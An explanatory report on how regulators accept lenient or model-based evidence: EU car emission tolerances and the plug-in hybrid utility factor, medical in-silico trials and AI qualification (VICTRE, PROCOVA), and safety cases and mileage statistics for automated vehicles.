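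The official justification for the first allowance had two parts. The Commission allowed 50 percent of the limit, or 40 mg/km, for measurement error because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The remaining 48 mg/km gave carmakers time to redesign their engines. Measurement error, the more technical-sounding reason, accounted for less than half of the excess over the limit.

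Even that part involved a choice, because an instrument can read too low as well as too high. A car that emits 110 mg/km and is measured correctly passes at a factor of 1.5, although it is well over the limit of 80. The margin ensures that a compliant car almost never fails because of a bad reading, but it also lets some cars over the limit pass. A regulator more worried about air quality could accept more wrongful failures in order to pass fewer of those cars.

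The JRC reviewed the instruments in 2017 and estimated the error for NOx at between 24 and 43 percent. In 2018 the EU used the top of that range to reduce the later factor to 1.43. Under the Euro 6e revision, which has applied to new models since September 2023, the factor is 1.1, or 88 mg/km. Instruments and procedures had improved, but the margin's fall from 50 percent to 10 in eight years also suggests that the first estimate was generous. Euro 7, the next set of standards, has applied to new models since 29 November 2026. It leaves the diesel limit at 80 mg/km and broadly keeps the Euro 6 conditions for road tests of cars.

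### The court cases

Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which wanted to keep polluting diesels off their streets, challenged the factors in court. Parliament and the member states had set the limit of 80 mg/km in a 2007 law and had given the Commission power to work out test procedures. On 13 December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had exceeded that power, because letting cars emit 168 mg/km on the road in effect changed the limit, which only the legislature could do. The judges partly annulled the regulation but left the factors in force temporarily so that the EU could respond.

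The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed. ACEA also took part in the case, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis. On 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the ruling because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). According to Climate Case Chart's *Ville de Paris and Others v European Commission*, the disagreement was over whether the regulation limited the cities' power to restrict traffic, as the General Court had thought.

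The higher court therefore never decided whether the Commission may loosen a statutory limit through a tolerance. The factors stayed in force, and the carmakers' part in obtaining them was lawful lobbying. People outside the committee could follow the lobbying because drafts leaked, the Dutch government explained its vote and the EMIS inquiry obtained internal documents. Corporate Europe Observatory's *'Dieselgate' report will help to wrench car emission rules from industry control* (2017) presents the inquiry's findings as evidence of corporate capture that delayed better tests. The delay is well documented, but capture is harder to show for the factors themselves, because governments with car factories to protect might have wanted lenient factors without ACEA's prompting.

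### Declaring too much CO2

Carmakers gained from low CO2 figures under the old NEDC test, but the change to the WLTP briefly gave them a reason to want high ones. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a WLTP baseline, which would depend on what companies declared during the changeover, so higher figures would lead to looser targets. High WLTP figures did no harm to compliance in the meantime, because the EU judged companies by figures on the NEDC scale until 2020.

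Suppose a company's cars really average 110 g/km on the new test. A 15 percent cut would set its target at 93.5 g/km. If the company declares figures 4.5 percent too high, its baseline rises to about 115 and its target to 97.7. At the EU's penalty of €95 for each gram over target, the 4.2-gram increase in the target is worth about €400 per car.

In July 2018 the Commission disclosed that this was probably happening. The JRC had test data for 114 cars and found that declared WLTP values were on average 4.5 percent higher than measured ones, and in some cases 13 percent higher. It also found signs that some companies had tested cars with a depleted battery, or with the system that stops the engine at traffic lights switched off. Declaring more than the measured value was lawful, and a cautious company might do so to be sure that every car off the production line complied. The JRC discovered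 the distortion only because it had both the declared and the measured values. The EU then changed the law so that the baseline would be calculated from measured values.

High declared values also make a new test look more accurate than it is, because they narrow the gap between official and on-road emissions. What companies chose to declare may therefore explain part of the WLTP's good result in 2018 and part of the apparent deterioration since.

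### The utility factor for plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and a combustion engine for when the battery runs down. The laboratory measures CO2 in both modes, and the regulator combines the two results with a utility factor, the share of the distance that it assumes people drive in battery mode:

official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

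*Good on Paper*, by the pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl (2026), gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on the battery and 160 g/km on petrol. If the procedure assumes that 75 percent of its driving is on the battery, its official figure is 40 g/km. If the procedure assumes 25 percent, the same laboratory results give 120 g/km. No tolerance in the rest of the procedure has such a large effect.

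EU law calculates the utility factor as 1 − exp(−f(d/dₙ)), where d is the car's electric range, f is a fixed polynomial and dₙ is a scaling distance set by the regulator. The larger dₙ is, the less electric driving the formula assumes. The original value was 800 km. Because early data showed much less electric driving than this value implied, the EU raised it to 2,200 km for new models in 2025 and scheduled a rise to 4,260 km for November 2026. For a car with a range of 80 km, the three values give utility factors of about 87, 59 and 38 percent. LeRaffl's car would have official figures of 22, 66 and 99 g/km.

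Even this schedule was a compromise. *Making PHEVs count*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, describes an early Commission draft that would have left most of the gap until around 2030, and a later, stricter draft that still left 25 g/km of it until 2027.

### What the fuel monitors recorded

New cars registered since 2021 must have a device that records the fuel they use. Manufacturers and member states collect the readings, and the Commission uses them to calculate the gap, as the European Environment Agency explains. For ordinary cars registered in 2021, the gap was 23.7 percent for petrol and 18.1 percent for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. These figures are higher than the ICCT's for similar years, probably because the devices also cover drivers who don't care enough about fuel to log it.

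The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids. Öko-Institut (2025) and the research institute Fraunhofer ISI analysed about one million of them, registered between 2021 and 2023. The cars used 5.9 litres per 100 km on average, about four times the official figure and not far below the 7.0 litres of new combustion cars. Their drivers covered only 27 to 31 percent of the distance electrically. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives newer data from 220,000 cars registered in 2024, which emitted 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the official test. Cars registered in 2023 emitted 138 g/km on the road and 28 g/km in the test.

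T&E opposes subsidies for these cars, but the measurements are official and came through the manufacturers. They can't be used to judge how well the 2025 correction works, because most cars from 2024 still had official figures based on the original factor. Öko-Institut estimated the correction's effect by recalculating the official values of the cars in its sample. The gap would be about 100 percent under the 2025 factor and 40 percent under the one due in November 2026. Reducing it to the 20 percent typical of combustion cars would need a scaling distance above 5,000 km.

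Manufacturers and their critics also disagree about what causes the gap. Carmakers usually point to owners who don't plug in. Öko-Institut found that this explained only part of the gap. Even in battery mode the cars burned 2.8 litres per 100 km, because the engine often starts when the driver accelerates hard or the cabin needs heat. Average emissions would therefore still be about 65 g/km if owners charged their cars perfectly. T&E's *Still smoking* attributes the growing gap to the design of heavier, more powerful cars whose electric motors are too weak for them.

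### The dispute over the 2026 correction

In a letter of 2 March 2026, the presidents of ACEA and of CLEPA, the association of parts suppliers, asked the Commission's president to keep the 2025 utility factor (Källenius and Zink, 2026, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*). Eighteen national associations supported the request. The two presidents cited jobs, long-term investments and competition from other regions, and warned that further tightening would push most plug-in hybrids above 50 g/km, the threshold for EU and national incentives for low-emission cars.

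The letter doesn't claim that the data are wrong. It argues that governments should build chargers and make charging cheaper instead of penalising the technology. It reports electric driving shares from about 15 percent in Romania to almost 50 percent in Scandinavia. The factor that the associations wanted to keep assumes 59 percent for a car with an 80 km range, which is higher than any share in their letter. The comparison is rough, since many of the cars on the road have shorter ranges.

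Their argument has some force if the utility factor is used to judge engineering, because a carmaker can't install chargers in Romania. It is much weaker if the factor is used to estimate what cars emit, as it is for EU climate targets.

In June 2026 the Commission still planned to apply the correction on 29 November. On 28 November it proposed postponing the correction until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. It said this would give manufacturers "temporary short-term flexibility" and a chance to invest in better cars (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). It also wanted "to maintain continuity and consistency" in the calculation and to reduce paperwork (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). From 2030 it would regularly update the factor using road data.

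The carmakers had asked for a freeze without a minimum range, so they did not get everything they wanted. But the average range of plug-in hybrids sold in 2024 was 78.4 km and rising, according to Källenius and Zink, so the 80 km minimum will exclude fewer and fewer new models. The Commission presents the minimum as an incentive to fit bigger batteries. T&E makes the same claim for the correction that the Commission postponed, citing models that carmakers upgraded after the 2025 change, in which longer range offset three-quarters of the rise in official CO2. A stricter factor rewards every extra kilometre of range, whereas the exemption gives its largest reward for reaching 80 km.

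Of these concessions, this one has the clearest link to a request. The associations asked for a freeze at the 2025 level, gave mainly industrial reasons, and received most of it for similar reasons. In 2015 the Commission could cite measurement error, but this time the measurements were evidence against the concession. None of it was illegal, and it is easy to trace because the German parliament's lobby register published the letter. Elected governments may decide that jobs in the car industry are worth some extra CO2. Öko-Institut put the extra CO2 at 7 million tonnes by 2045 for Germany alone if the EU suspended the correction. Governments could accept it openly by relaxing the fleet targets, and *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035* (Leroy, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's environment committee voted to do so on 4 November.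 A concession inside the utility factor is harder to see, because buyers and tax offices take the resulting figure for a measurement.

The proposal would apply retroactively from 29 November. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) notes that member states and the European Parliament can still object. National representatives on the EU's motor vehicle committee are due to vote on 8 December 2026.

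## Accepting computer models in place of trials: medicine

Medical regulators accept predictions from models far larger than the utility factor for plug-in hybrids. Some of these models replace animal tests or reduce the number of patients in a trial. The developer has to persuade the regulator that the model is good enough, and often holds most of the data that could show that it isn't.

### Simulated patients and devices

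In-silico evidence comes from computer simulation. For example, a company with a new heart valve can simulate blood flowing through it instead of pumping fluid through a prototype on a bench. An in-silico clinical trial also simulates the patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a study that evaluates a medical intervention on a cohort of computational patient models. FDA staff wrote the paper with colleagues from the device maker Medtronic and from Imperial College London. Some virtual patients are based on a real person's scans. Others are synthetic, with characteristics that software draws from a statistical distribution.

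Simulation can answer questions that would be unethical or very slow to answer with people. The radio waves in an MRI scanner can heat a metal implant and burn the tissue around it, so engineers calculate the heating in 15 detailed body models instead of testing it on patients. Medtronic's Micra pacemaker sits inside the heart, held in place by small hooks that could break from repeated bending. Such breaks take years to appear, so Medtronic ran 50 million simulations to estimate how often they would happen. By 2017, almost all new drug applications also included some modelling, according to FDA's *Promoting Innovation in Medical Product Assessment*.

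A simulation also gives its designers choices that a human trial doesn't. They can give the same virtual patient both the device and the alternative, and remove virtual patients whose bodies behave implausibly. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a simulated trial of a flow diverter, a mesh tube that slows the blood entering a bulge in a brain artery so that it clots and the bulge closes. The researchers began with more than 300 artery models and kept 82, dropping some because of the bulge's shape and others because the computer mesh was poor. Because they could not simulate whether the bulge closed, they counted a treatment as successful if blood in the bulge slowed by more than 35 percent. Each choice may be sensible, but a company that made them after seeing the results could make its device look better, much as a carmaker could improve its test results by choosing which car is tested.

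### The credibility procedure

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard called V&V 40 in 2018 for deciding how far to trust a model of a medical device. The FDA published its own recommendations in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). *Computational modeling and simulation* (Mezher, 2022) reported that the draft of these recommendations set out nine steps and relied heavily on V&V 40. Credibility here means trust in a model's predictions for a particular context of use, rather than trust in the model in general.

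Suppose a company makes a stent, a metal tube that holds an artery open, in twelve sizes. It starts with the question of interest, which might be whether any size will crack within ten years. It then states the context of use, including what the model will contribute to the answer. The company could use the model to find the size most likely to crack and then test that size on a bench, or it could rely on the model alone.

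Next, the company rates the model risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm could follow if the decision is wrong. A cracked stent is equally dangerous with or without bench tests, but the model has much more influence without them, so the company needs stronger evidence for it. If the same software only predicted wear in a removable wrist splint, weaker evidence might be enough, even without bench tests.

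The evidence comes from three kinds of work. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly. For example, engineers divide the simulated stent into smaller and smaller pieces until the answer stops changing. Validation compares the predictions with real measurements, such as the bending of actual stents. Uncertainty quantification varies inputs such as the thickness of the metal within realistic limits and records how much the prediction changes. The regulator expects more of this work when the model risk is higher.

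V&V 40 sets its requirements "in proportion to risk" but doesn't specify how close a prediction must come to a measurement. In each case, the company proposes the risk rating and the acceptable error for its own model, and the FDA's reviewers decide whether they agree. This is hard to avoid, because a 10 percent error could be trivial for one device and fatal for another, but it makes the strictness of the procedure depend on the reviewers.

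Validation is also weakest for the models that link a device's performance to what happens to the patient. Bench measurements can show whether a simulated stent bends correctly. But many simulated trials also need a model that converts an engineering result into a clinical outcome, such as death or a hospital stay, and some need a model of the surgeon or radiologist. Pathmanathan and colleagues knew of no example in which anyone had validated either kind of model against independent data.

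### Who wrote the procedure

ASME's early slide deck *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices* lists four officers of the committee that wrote V&V 40: a chair from Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation; two vice-chairs, one from the FDA and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent; and a secretary from ASME. Tina Morrison, the FDA vice-chair, later became chair. In ASME's *Streamlined medical device development process will improve access and affordability of innovations*, she said that the agency had been pleased to "help lead" the work. A course description from ASME (2022) credits the standard to close collaboration between device developers, regulators and other industry stakeholders, but doesn't mention patients.

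The FDA later recognised the standard, built its guidance on it, and gave the committee an award. Unlike in the European emissions case, where carmakers lobbied from outside for looser numbers, FDA staff helped to lead the drafting and could object to a weak clause before it became an industry norm. But an agency may be slow to notice faults in a standard it has helped to write and has since endorsed.

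The same small community also meets in other organisations. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a US partnership of companies and government bodies, has a modelling committee that includes FDA scientists and a modeller from Boston Scientific, according to MDIC's *Computational Modeling and Simulation Steering Committee*. Two committee members, one from the FDA and one from Medtronic, also wrote the 2024 credibility paper with Pathmanathan. In Europe, the Avicenna Alliance, an association of companies and academic modellers that grew out of an EU-funded project, campaigns for regulators to accept in-silico evidence. Such groups help explain why agencies and companies use the same vocabulary, but their membership lists don't show that any particular method was too lenient.

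### A diabetes simulator in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar and uses a control algorithm to set how much insulin a pump delivers. A bad algorithm can kill a patient by giving too much insulin, which causes dangerously low blood sugar. Developers used to test their algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

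Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to replace that stage. The 2008 version uses 13 differential equations to track how sugar and insulin move through the body. Each virtual patient is a set of values for the equations' 26 free parameters, and the team generated 300 of them: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The simulator also models sensor and pump errors.

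The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials on 18 January 2008, according to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers. The Virginia team received permission for a human trial based on simulation alone on 17 April, and the Padova team received permission in May. The slides also show that the Jaeb Center, a non-profit research centre with a full copy of the simulator, ran the official tests, rather than the people who had designed the algorithms. A researcher in a consortium funded by a diabetes charity submitted an algorithm to the center, which ran the virtual trials, and the FDA then responded.

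The model had known weaknesses. Its developers had fitted the underlying description of blood sugar to 204 healthy people, according to Visentin's doctoral thesis at Padova. The 2008 and 2013 versions also left out variation over the day, so the same meal produced an identical curve at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Real patients respond to insulin differently at different hours, and many have a rise in blood sugar around dawn. An algorithm that handled mornings badly could therefore have passed. The simulator's behaviour at low blood sugar, the most dangerous range, also needed improvement until the 2013 version, according to Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*.

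Accepting the simulator was still reasonable because its context of use was narrow. It replaced animals, which are also imperfect models of a child with diabetes, and an algorithm that passed went on to a supervised human trial, not to the market. *Diabetes Technology* cautions that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in patients, and describes the simulator as a way to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. Designers who practise long enough on the same 300 simulated patients can fit their algorithm to them, as can also happen with a fixed driving cycle.

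### The FDA's own imaging trial

The FDA has also built a simulated trial itself. Digital breast tomosynthesis combines X-ray images taken from many angles into slices of the breast, so overlapping tissue is less likely to hide a tumour than in the flat images of mammography. When Siemens applied to the FDA to use tomosynthesis in place of mammography on one of its machines, it submitted a human trial in which women had both scans and so received two doses of radiation.

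In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018), Badano, Graff and colleagues, all at the FDA, repeated the comparison by computer in a project called VICTRE. Their software generated virtual breasts of varying size and density, compressed them, inserted lesions into some of them, and simulated X-rays passing through the tissue into a model of the Siemens detector. Thirty computational readers then classified each image by whether it contained a lesion.

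The main result was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader will rate a randomly chosen image with a lesion as more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

| | Human trial | VICTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 326 women | 2,986 virtual patients |
| Readers | 31 radiologists | 30 computational readers |
| Time taken | about 4 years | 1.75 years |
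| AUC, mammography | 0.818 | 0.901 |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.861 | 0.960 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Gain, masses | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Gain, calcifications | −0.047 | 0.027 |

Overall, the simulation and the human trial both favoured tomosynthesis, and the gains they found differed by less than the standard error of the difference. Badano and colleagues concluded that the FDA would have made a similar decision from the simulation. They estimated that the simulation took about a third of the resources that the trial did.

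The results disagree on calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. The computational readers did better with tomosynthesis and the radiologists did worse, although the radiologists' result is uncertain. The gap is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Badano and colleagues point out that their virtual patients never moved, which may have made the smallest deposits look sharper than they would in a clinic, and that the human trial defined calcified lesions more broadly. The computational readers were also given the exact location to check, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole image. Someone who accepted VICTRE for breast lesions in general would have missed this disagreement, which is a good reason to define a context of use by type of lesion.

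The team took precautions against bias. It adjusted the lesions until mammography performed about as well as earlier studies had reported, but it did not analyse tomosynthesis results while developing the models. It stopped changing the models before the pilot stage. It consulted a technical committee that included industry representatives, but Siemens had no role in designing or running the study. The code and data are public. However, the human trial had ended before the simulation began, and predicting a result before anyone knows it would be a harder test. Simulation also has not ended the need for patients. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that a trial with more than 100,000 participants is comparing the same two techniques.

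### How a developer gets a method qualified

A regulator usually judges a method in confidence, as part of an application for one product, so the next company has to justify the method again. In formal qualification, the developer submits the method separately from any product, for a stated context of use. If the regulator agrees, it publishes an opinion that other companies can rely on. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does this through its committee on human medicines and invites public comments on a draft. The FDA has similar programmes for drugs and devices.

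Unlearn.AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI forecasts for clinical trials, obtained such an opinion for a method called PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug or a placebo. Some patients would deteriorate faster than others whatever they took, which makes the drug's effect harder to see. PROCOVA uses a model trained on past patients to forecast how each participant would do on placebo. Statisticians then use a standard analysis to remove the variation that the forecasts explain.

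The saving follows from a short calculation. If the forecasts correlate with the real outcomes at R, they explain a share R² of the variance and leave 1 − R². The number of patients needed to detect a given effect is proportional to the remaining variance, so

patients needed with PROCOVA ≈ (1 − R²) × patients needed without it

With R = 0.5, the trial needs 25 percent fewer patients, or 300 instead of 400. With R = 0.8 it needs 64 percent fewer, or 144.

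Unlearn's real example gave a smaller reduction in trial size. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) describes how the company trained models on data from 6,919 people with early Alzheimer's disease and reanalysed a completed trial with 402 participants. In patients held back from training, its deep-learning model's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with actual outcomes. The company multiplied this by 0.9 in case the model did worse in the new trial, which gave 0.387. The proportional reduction in sample size is roughly the square of that figure, so the redesigned trial needed 343 people, 15 percent fewer.

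That factor of 0.9 works like a tolerance, and the EMA remarked that Unlearn had given no clear rationale for it. The company later proposed, as rules of thumb, that the factor could be close to 1 after extensive validation on outside data but might be 0.5 if the developer had built and checked the model on the same data. With a factor of 0.5, the Alzheimer's trial would have needed about 19 fewer participants, instead of 59 fewer.

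Unlearn measured these savings against an analysis with no adjustment, but many trials already adjust for facts such as the patient's condition at the start. If those facts alone correlate with the outcome at 0.4, a forecast with R = 0.5 reduces the sample by only about another 11 percent. In Unlearn's simulations, the forecast added nothing when the outcome was a simple sum of characteristics the analysis already adjusted for.

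### What the EMA accepted and what it left out

The EMA accepted the adjustment itself for mid- and late-stage drug trials that measure a continuous outcome, such as a memory score. Its main reason was that PROCOVA is a special case of an analysis that statisticians have long used. Because patients are randomised, a bad forecast is equally bad in both groups and so doesn't make a useless drug look effective. A company that trusts its forecast too much will probably run a trial too small to detect a real benefit, which mostly harms the company. In the terms of V&V 40, the decision consequence of a bad forecast is low.

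Safety is the exception, because a trial also has to include enough people to reveal side effects, and the EMA insisted on this. In the Alzheimer's trial, 238 people took the active treatment, which gives a 91 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a hundred. If a forecast with R = 0.8 allowed the company to cut that group to 86, the chance would fall to 58 percent.

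The EMA declined to qualify any procedure for building the forecasting model, the part that involves AI. Unlearn had tried only a few settings, and the committee could not predict whether forecasts would work in other diseases. It also said that excluding people who had dropped out of the Alzheimer's trial, as Unlearn had done, would not be acceptable for regulatory purposes.

EMA's *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022) collects public comments that show where outsiders thought the company had too much influence. A subcommittee of the International Society for Clinical Biostatistics complained that the draft read "like marketing" and failed to distinguish the EMA from Unlearn, since it used phrases such as "our proposed" method in an official document. The drug company MSD worried that a sponsor could build several models and choose the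 one with the best result. Two academic statisticians, Kelly Van Lancker and Stijn Vansteelandt, accepted that PROCOVA was valid but recommended against it because other methods achieve as much or more without historical data.

The EMA labelled the sections that Unlearn had written, which still fill more than half of the 33 pages. It added that it did not mean to single out one method, and that building the model was a necessary part of the procedure. It did not fully accept MSD's objection, because a company must finalise its model before the trial's results are known. That rule stops a company from choosing a model by its effect on the results. The company could still choose the model that looks best on old data and plan too small a trial. The EMA told the two academics that a lack of evidence for using historical data was no reason to advise against it.

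Unlearn had a large and visible influence on the final document. The company chose the method, framed the six questions that the EMA answered, and wrote the handbook, which began as a checklist and grew as the EMA asked for more detail. The EMA narrowed the claim and declined to qualify the AI part, but Unlearn then announced in a press release that the agency had qualified its "AI-powered method". Someone who read only the press release would misunderstand the context of use.

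### Rules for AI models

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models built from physics or known mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that it does not apply to standalone machine learning. In January 2025 the agency issued a separate draft for AI models whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes seven steps, which begin, as the 2023 guidance does, with the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. The developer then plans its credibility checks, carries them out, documents them and decides whether the model is adequate. The draft isn't binding and doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026)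 still described it as a draft on 22 October 2026.

The same ideas appear in M15, a guideline on modelling in drug development from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). At the ICH, regulators and drug industry associations draft guidelines together, but only the regulators give final approval. The table of contents in the FDA's edition includes the question of interest, the context of use, model influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

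The procedure is harder to apply to machine learning. An engineer who doubts a stent model can check its equations against physics. A neural network that forecasts memory loss has no such equations, so trust in it has to come almost entirely from validation, which makes the choice of validation data even more important.

Regulators have started by qualifying AI tools for narrow tasks. In March 2025 the EMA qualified AIM-NASH, a tool from the US company PathAI that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a severe form of fatty liver disease. The FDA qualified it that December. A pathologist still reviews the tool's output, and the EMA's opinion applies to a locked version of the model, so a major change would need a new qualification. The EMA gave another company, Owkin, only a letter of support, which is weaker than qualification, for AI models that predict survival in two cancers.

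### Limits on influence, and the data that sponsors hold

The narrow context of use is probably the strongest limit on developers here. In May 2026, two statisticians from European regulators met online with twelve from industry. According to the minutes from EFSPI (2026), the European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, the regulators held that a qualification opinion covers a specific context of use, not the principle of a new method. Almost four years after the opinion on PROCOVA, few companies had submitted trials that used combined forecasts like PROCOVA's, so qualification had not made such methods routine. The regulators were sceptical about reducing sample sizes in this way and disliked scores that nobody could interpret. The industry statisticians asked why a score that only improves precision needs to be interpretable.

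The minutes also show a regulator protecting its independence in a small but practical way. The European statisticians wanted more training in Bayesian methods, which combine new data with earlier knowledge, but they ruled out courses given by industry to regulators alone and required any training to be open to everyone. They also said they work case by case and in writing, while the industry statisticians found informal dialogue more helpful. Written exchanges are slower, but they leave a record that outsiders may later obtain.

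A regulator that can build models is also harder to mislead. The FDA's device centre has a research programme on the credibility of computational models, one of 20 in its science and engineering laboratories, according to FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program*. Few of the agencies now responsible for AI have a comparable programme.

None of this gives outsiders the validation data. Unlearn could train its Alzheimer's models on two shared research databases, but for many diseases the best records of past patients are in the files of the companies that ran the trials. VICTRE's code is public, but the human results that Badano and colleagues compared it with came from unpublished data in Siemens's application. The Siemens software that turns X-rays into slices was also proprietary, so the researchers had to use a substitute. A company can validate its model only on the past trials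 that suit it, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the others can't ask for them.

One remedy is to make a model's influence on a new trial's result depend on how well the model agrees with that trial. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a statistical method, developed for fractures in the wires of implanted defibrillators, that runs a simulated trial alongside a human one. If the two agree closely, the virtual patients count towards the result, up to a maximum set in advance. If they disagree, the virtual patients count for little or nothing. The method also penalises a model more for predicting too few failures than too many. The developer still runs the human trial, but can no longer choose which old data to test the model against.

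## Accepting a safety argument in place of a fixed test: automated vehicles

Regulators could accept the diabetes simulator because it was used to answer one narrow question before a supervised trial. An automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all the driving while switched on, has to handle nearly anything that happens on a road. No practical set of test manoeuvres covers all of that, and companies could tune their cars to a published set, as carmakers did with the NEDC. Regulators have therefore turned to the safety case, in which the developer argues that its system is safe enough and supplies the evidence. A simpler approach would be to let the cars drive on the road and measure how many deaths occur.

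### Why road miles are not enough

Suppose a company's cars kill people at a constant average rate of r deaths per mile. The chance that they drive n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, the company needs a death-free record so long that cars with rate r would have had only a 5 percent chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

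miles needed = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied an equivalent formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet, the best known at the time, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

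Commoner events need far fewer miles:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |

These figures are minimums because they apply only if nothing goes wrong. One death raises the first requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent, the company must observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates in the billions from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which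 doesn't depend on the normal distribution.

The confidence level is also a choice. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

The formula also assumes that the death rate stays constant, but developers keep changing their software and moving into new cities. Miles driven with last year's version count as evidence for this year's only if someone can show that the changes made nothing worse. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor agreed with Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, that such assumptions are normally wrong. The contributor still defended the calculation as a check on overconfidence, because a claim that fails under the most favourable assumptions would also fail under realistic ones.

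### California's disengagement counts

Regulators wanted something they could count sooner. For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements, the occasions when the system switched off or the test driver took over for safety reasons. Journalists used the reports to rank the companies. The Chinese company Baidu came first for 2019, with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, with 13,219.

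Baidu's result came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. With so few events, its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles, so its figure was much more reliable, but even a reliable disengagement rate is weak evidence of safety. A company that tests on empty roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco. A company can also improve its rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before they take over, which is dangerous.

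In early 2020 Waymo, Aurora and Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, publicly criticised the measure. Companies have an obvious interest in discrediting a number that outsiders use to rank them, but Waymo and Cruise were near the top of the table, and anyone could check their reasoning. Their advice was useful, although it left California without a measure that the public could follow.

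### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as the claim that a driverless taxi poses no unreasonable risk to anyone when it drives in a particular suburb, in snow-free weather, on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The developer divides the claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test, for example, that the taxi will not hit people who cross the road at night.

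The evidence for that smaller claim could be 400 runs on a test track with a moving dummy, 50,000 simulated crossings, and measurements of the brakes. The argument gives the reasons this evidence supports the claim. These might be that the simulated crossings include every way people usually cross, that the simulator's results match the track results wherever the engineers compared them, and that the brakes work as well on the suburb's roads as on the track. Without the argument, a reviewer could not tell whether the test results left anything out.

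A reviewer can object that the claim leaves out something important. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. A developer's proof that its taxi sees pedestrians ahead of it would not have covered a person under the car.

Reviewers can challenge a safety argument by looking for a step that doesn't follow. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the laser sensor also misses one in 1,000. The developer multiplies the two rates and concludes that both sensors will miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million, which is correct if the failures are independent. But if heavy rain blinds both sensors to one pedestrian in 10,000, the real rate is at least 100 times the developer's figure, even though both measurements were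 accurate.

The evidence may also be weaker than it looks. By the formula above, 400 track runs without a collision show only that the failure rate is probably below 3/400, or one crossing in 133. A reviewer would ask which software version the company tested, who chose the runs, and whether anyone discarded a failed one. The reviewer also needs a credibility check for the simulated crossings, like those for medical models. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. A good safety case lists the defeaters its writers considered and explains how they answered each.

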